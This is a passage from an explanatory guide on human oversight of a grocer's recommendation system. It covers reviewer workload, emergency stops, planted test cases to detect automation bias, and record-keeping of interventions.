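The triggers are based on earlier figures. If 400 of the 20,000 customers in the holdout group sharply increase their spending, the analyst's limit for a group of the same size that sees personalised recommendations is 500. A difference of 100 would rarely occur by chance. Three identical faults among 200 randomly sampled recommendations suggest that about 1.5% of recommendations, or 900,000 a day, have the same fault.

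With invented but plausible workloads, the plan needs the following hours each week:

- Two changes to approve, at one hour for each of three people: 6 hours
- Twenty new product sets a day, at 90 seconds each: 3.5 hours
- 300 blocked products, at 30 seconds each: 2.5 hours
- Fifty customer histories, at 10 minutes each: 8.3 hours
- Thirty complaints, at 20 minutes each: 10 hours
- 200 random recommendations a day, at 30 seconds each: 11.7 hours

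That comes to 42 hours, about one full-time job, though several people have to share it because no employee has all the skills. The total excludes the duty engineer's shifts, but the grocer already needs someone on call to keep its website running. Reviewing every blocked recommendation would take 3,500 hours a week.

A stop should be as narrow as the problem allows. If one "Frequently bought together" row is dangerous, the engineer can switch off those rows for that category. If the cause is unclear, the whole site should go back to a list of best sellers that staff have already checked, with every allergy filter and customer setting still active. Each hour of delay means another 2.5 million recommendations.

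The grocer's managers should agree in advance on the cost of stopping personalised recommendations because of a false alarm. Suppose the recommendations earn €48,000 a day more than the list of best sellers. A three-hour false alarm would then cost €6,000. If managers have already accepted that loss, the duty engineer won't have to ask the sales department for permission during an emergency. Staff should rehearse a stop twice a year, at night if necessary.

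Restoring the previous version doesn't fully undo a fault. The log still contains the clicks and purchases that resulted from the faulty version, and the next retraining would use them. Engineers have to remove that period's data from the training set before they resume retraining.

### Recording whether review made a difference

How often reviewers overrule the system doesn't show how well they review it. EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The system may have been right that often, or the officers may have stopped thinking about its recommendations.

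The grocer can tell these apart by planting cases. Airport X-ray screening software inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, then shows the operator whether she caught them. Over a few months, the grocer can mix the 200 planted dangers from its filter test into reviewers' work without showing them to customers. If reviewers see 100 of them with a false "safe" verdict from the filter and 100 without any verdict, the difference in how many they catch measures automation bias. If they catch 60 without the verdict and only 35 with it, the verdict is making review much worse, and the grocer should remove it from the screen.

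For real cases, the record should include what the reviewer saw, what she decided and why, what changed in the system and what customers saw afterwards. Suppose the reviewer notices that the limit on slimming products doesn't cover meal-replacement shakes and has them added. Engineers then run the old and corrected versions on the same month of customer data in a test copy of the system. The old version would have shown 3,000 customers more slimming products than the limit allows, while the corrected version would have kept every customer within it. That comparison is much better evidence that the review had an effect than a note that the reviewer completed 50 reviews.

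The record must also include warnings that managers rejected, with the name of whoever rejected them. Otherwise, if a customer comes to harm, the company can blame a reviewer who had asked for the system to stop.

Managers should look at the whole record every three months. If reviewers have changed nothing and also missed most of the planted cases, the review isn't working. If they caught the planted cases and found few real problems, the grocer can move some of the reviewers' time to other products. In its checklist, the EDPS treats frequent real interventions as evidence of a faulty design, and says that such a system should not go into production until it is fixed.
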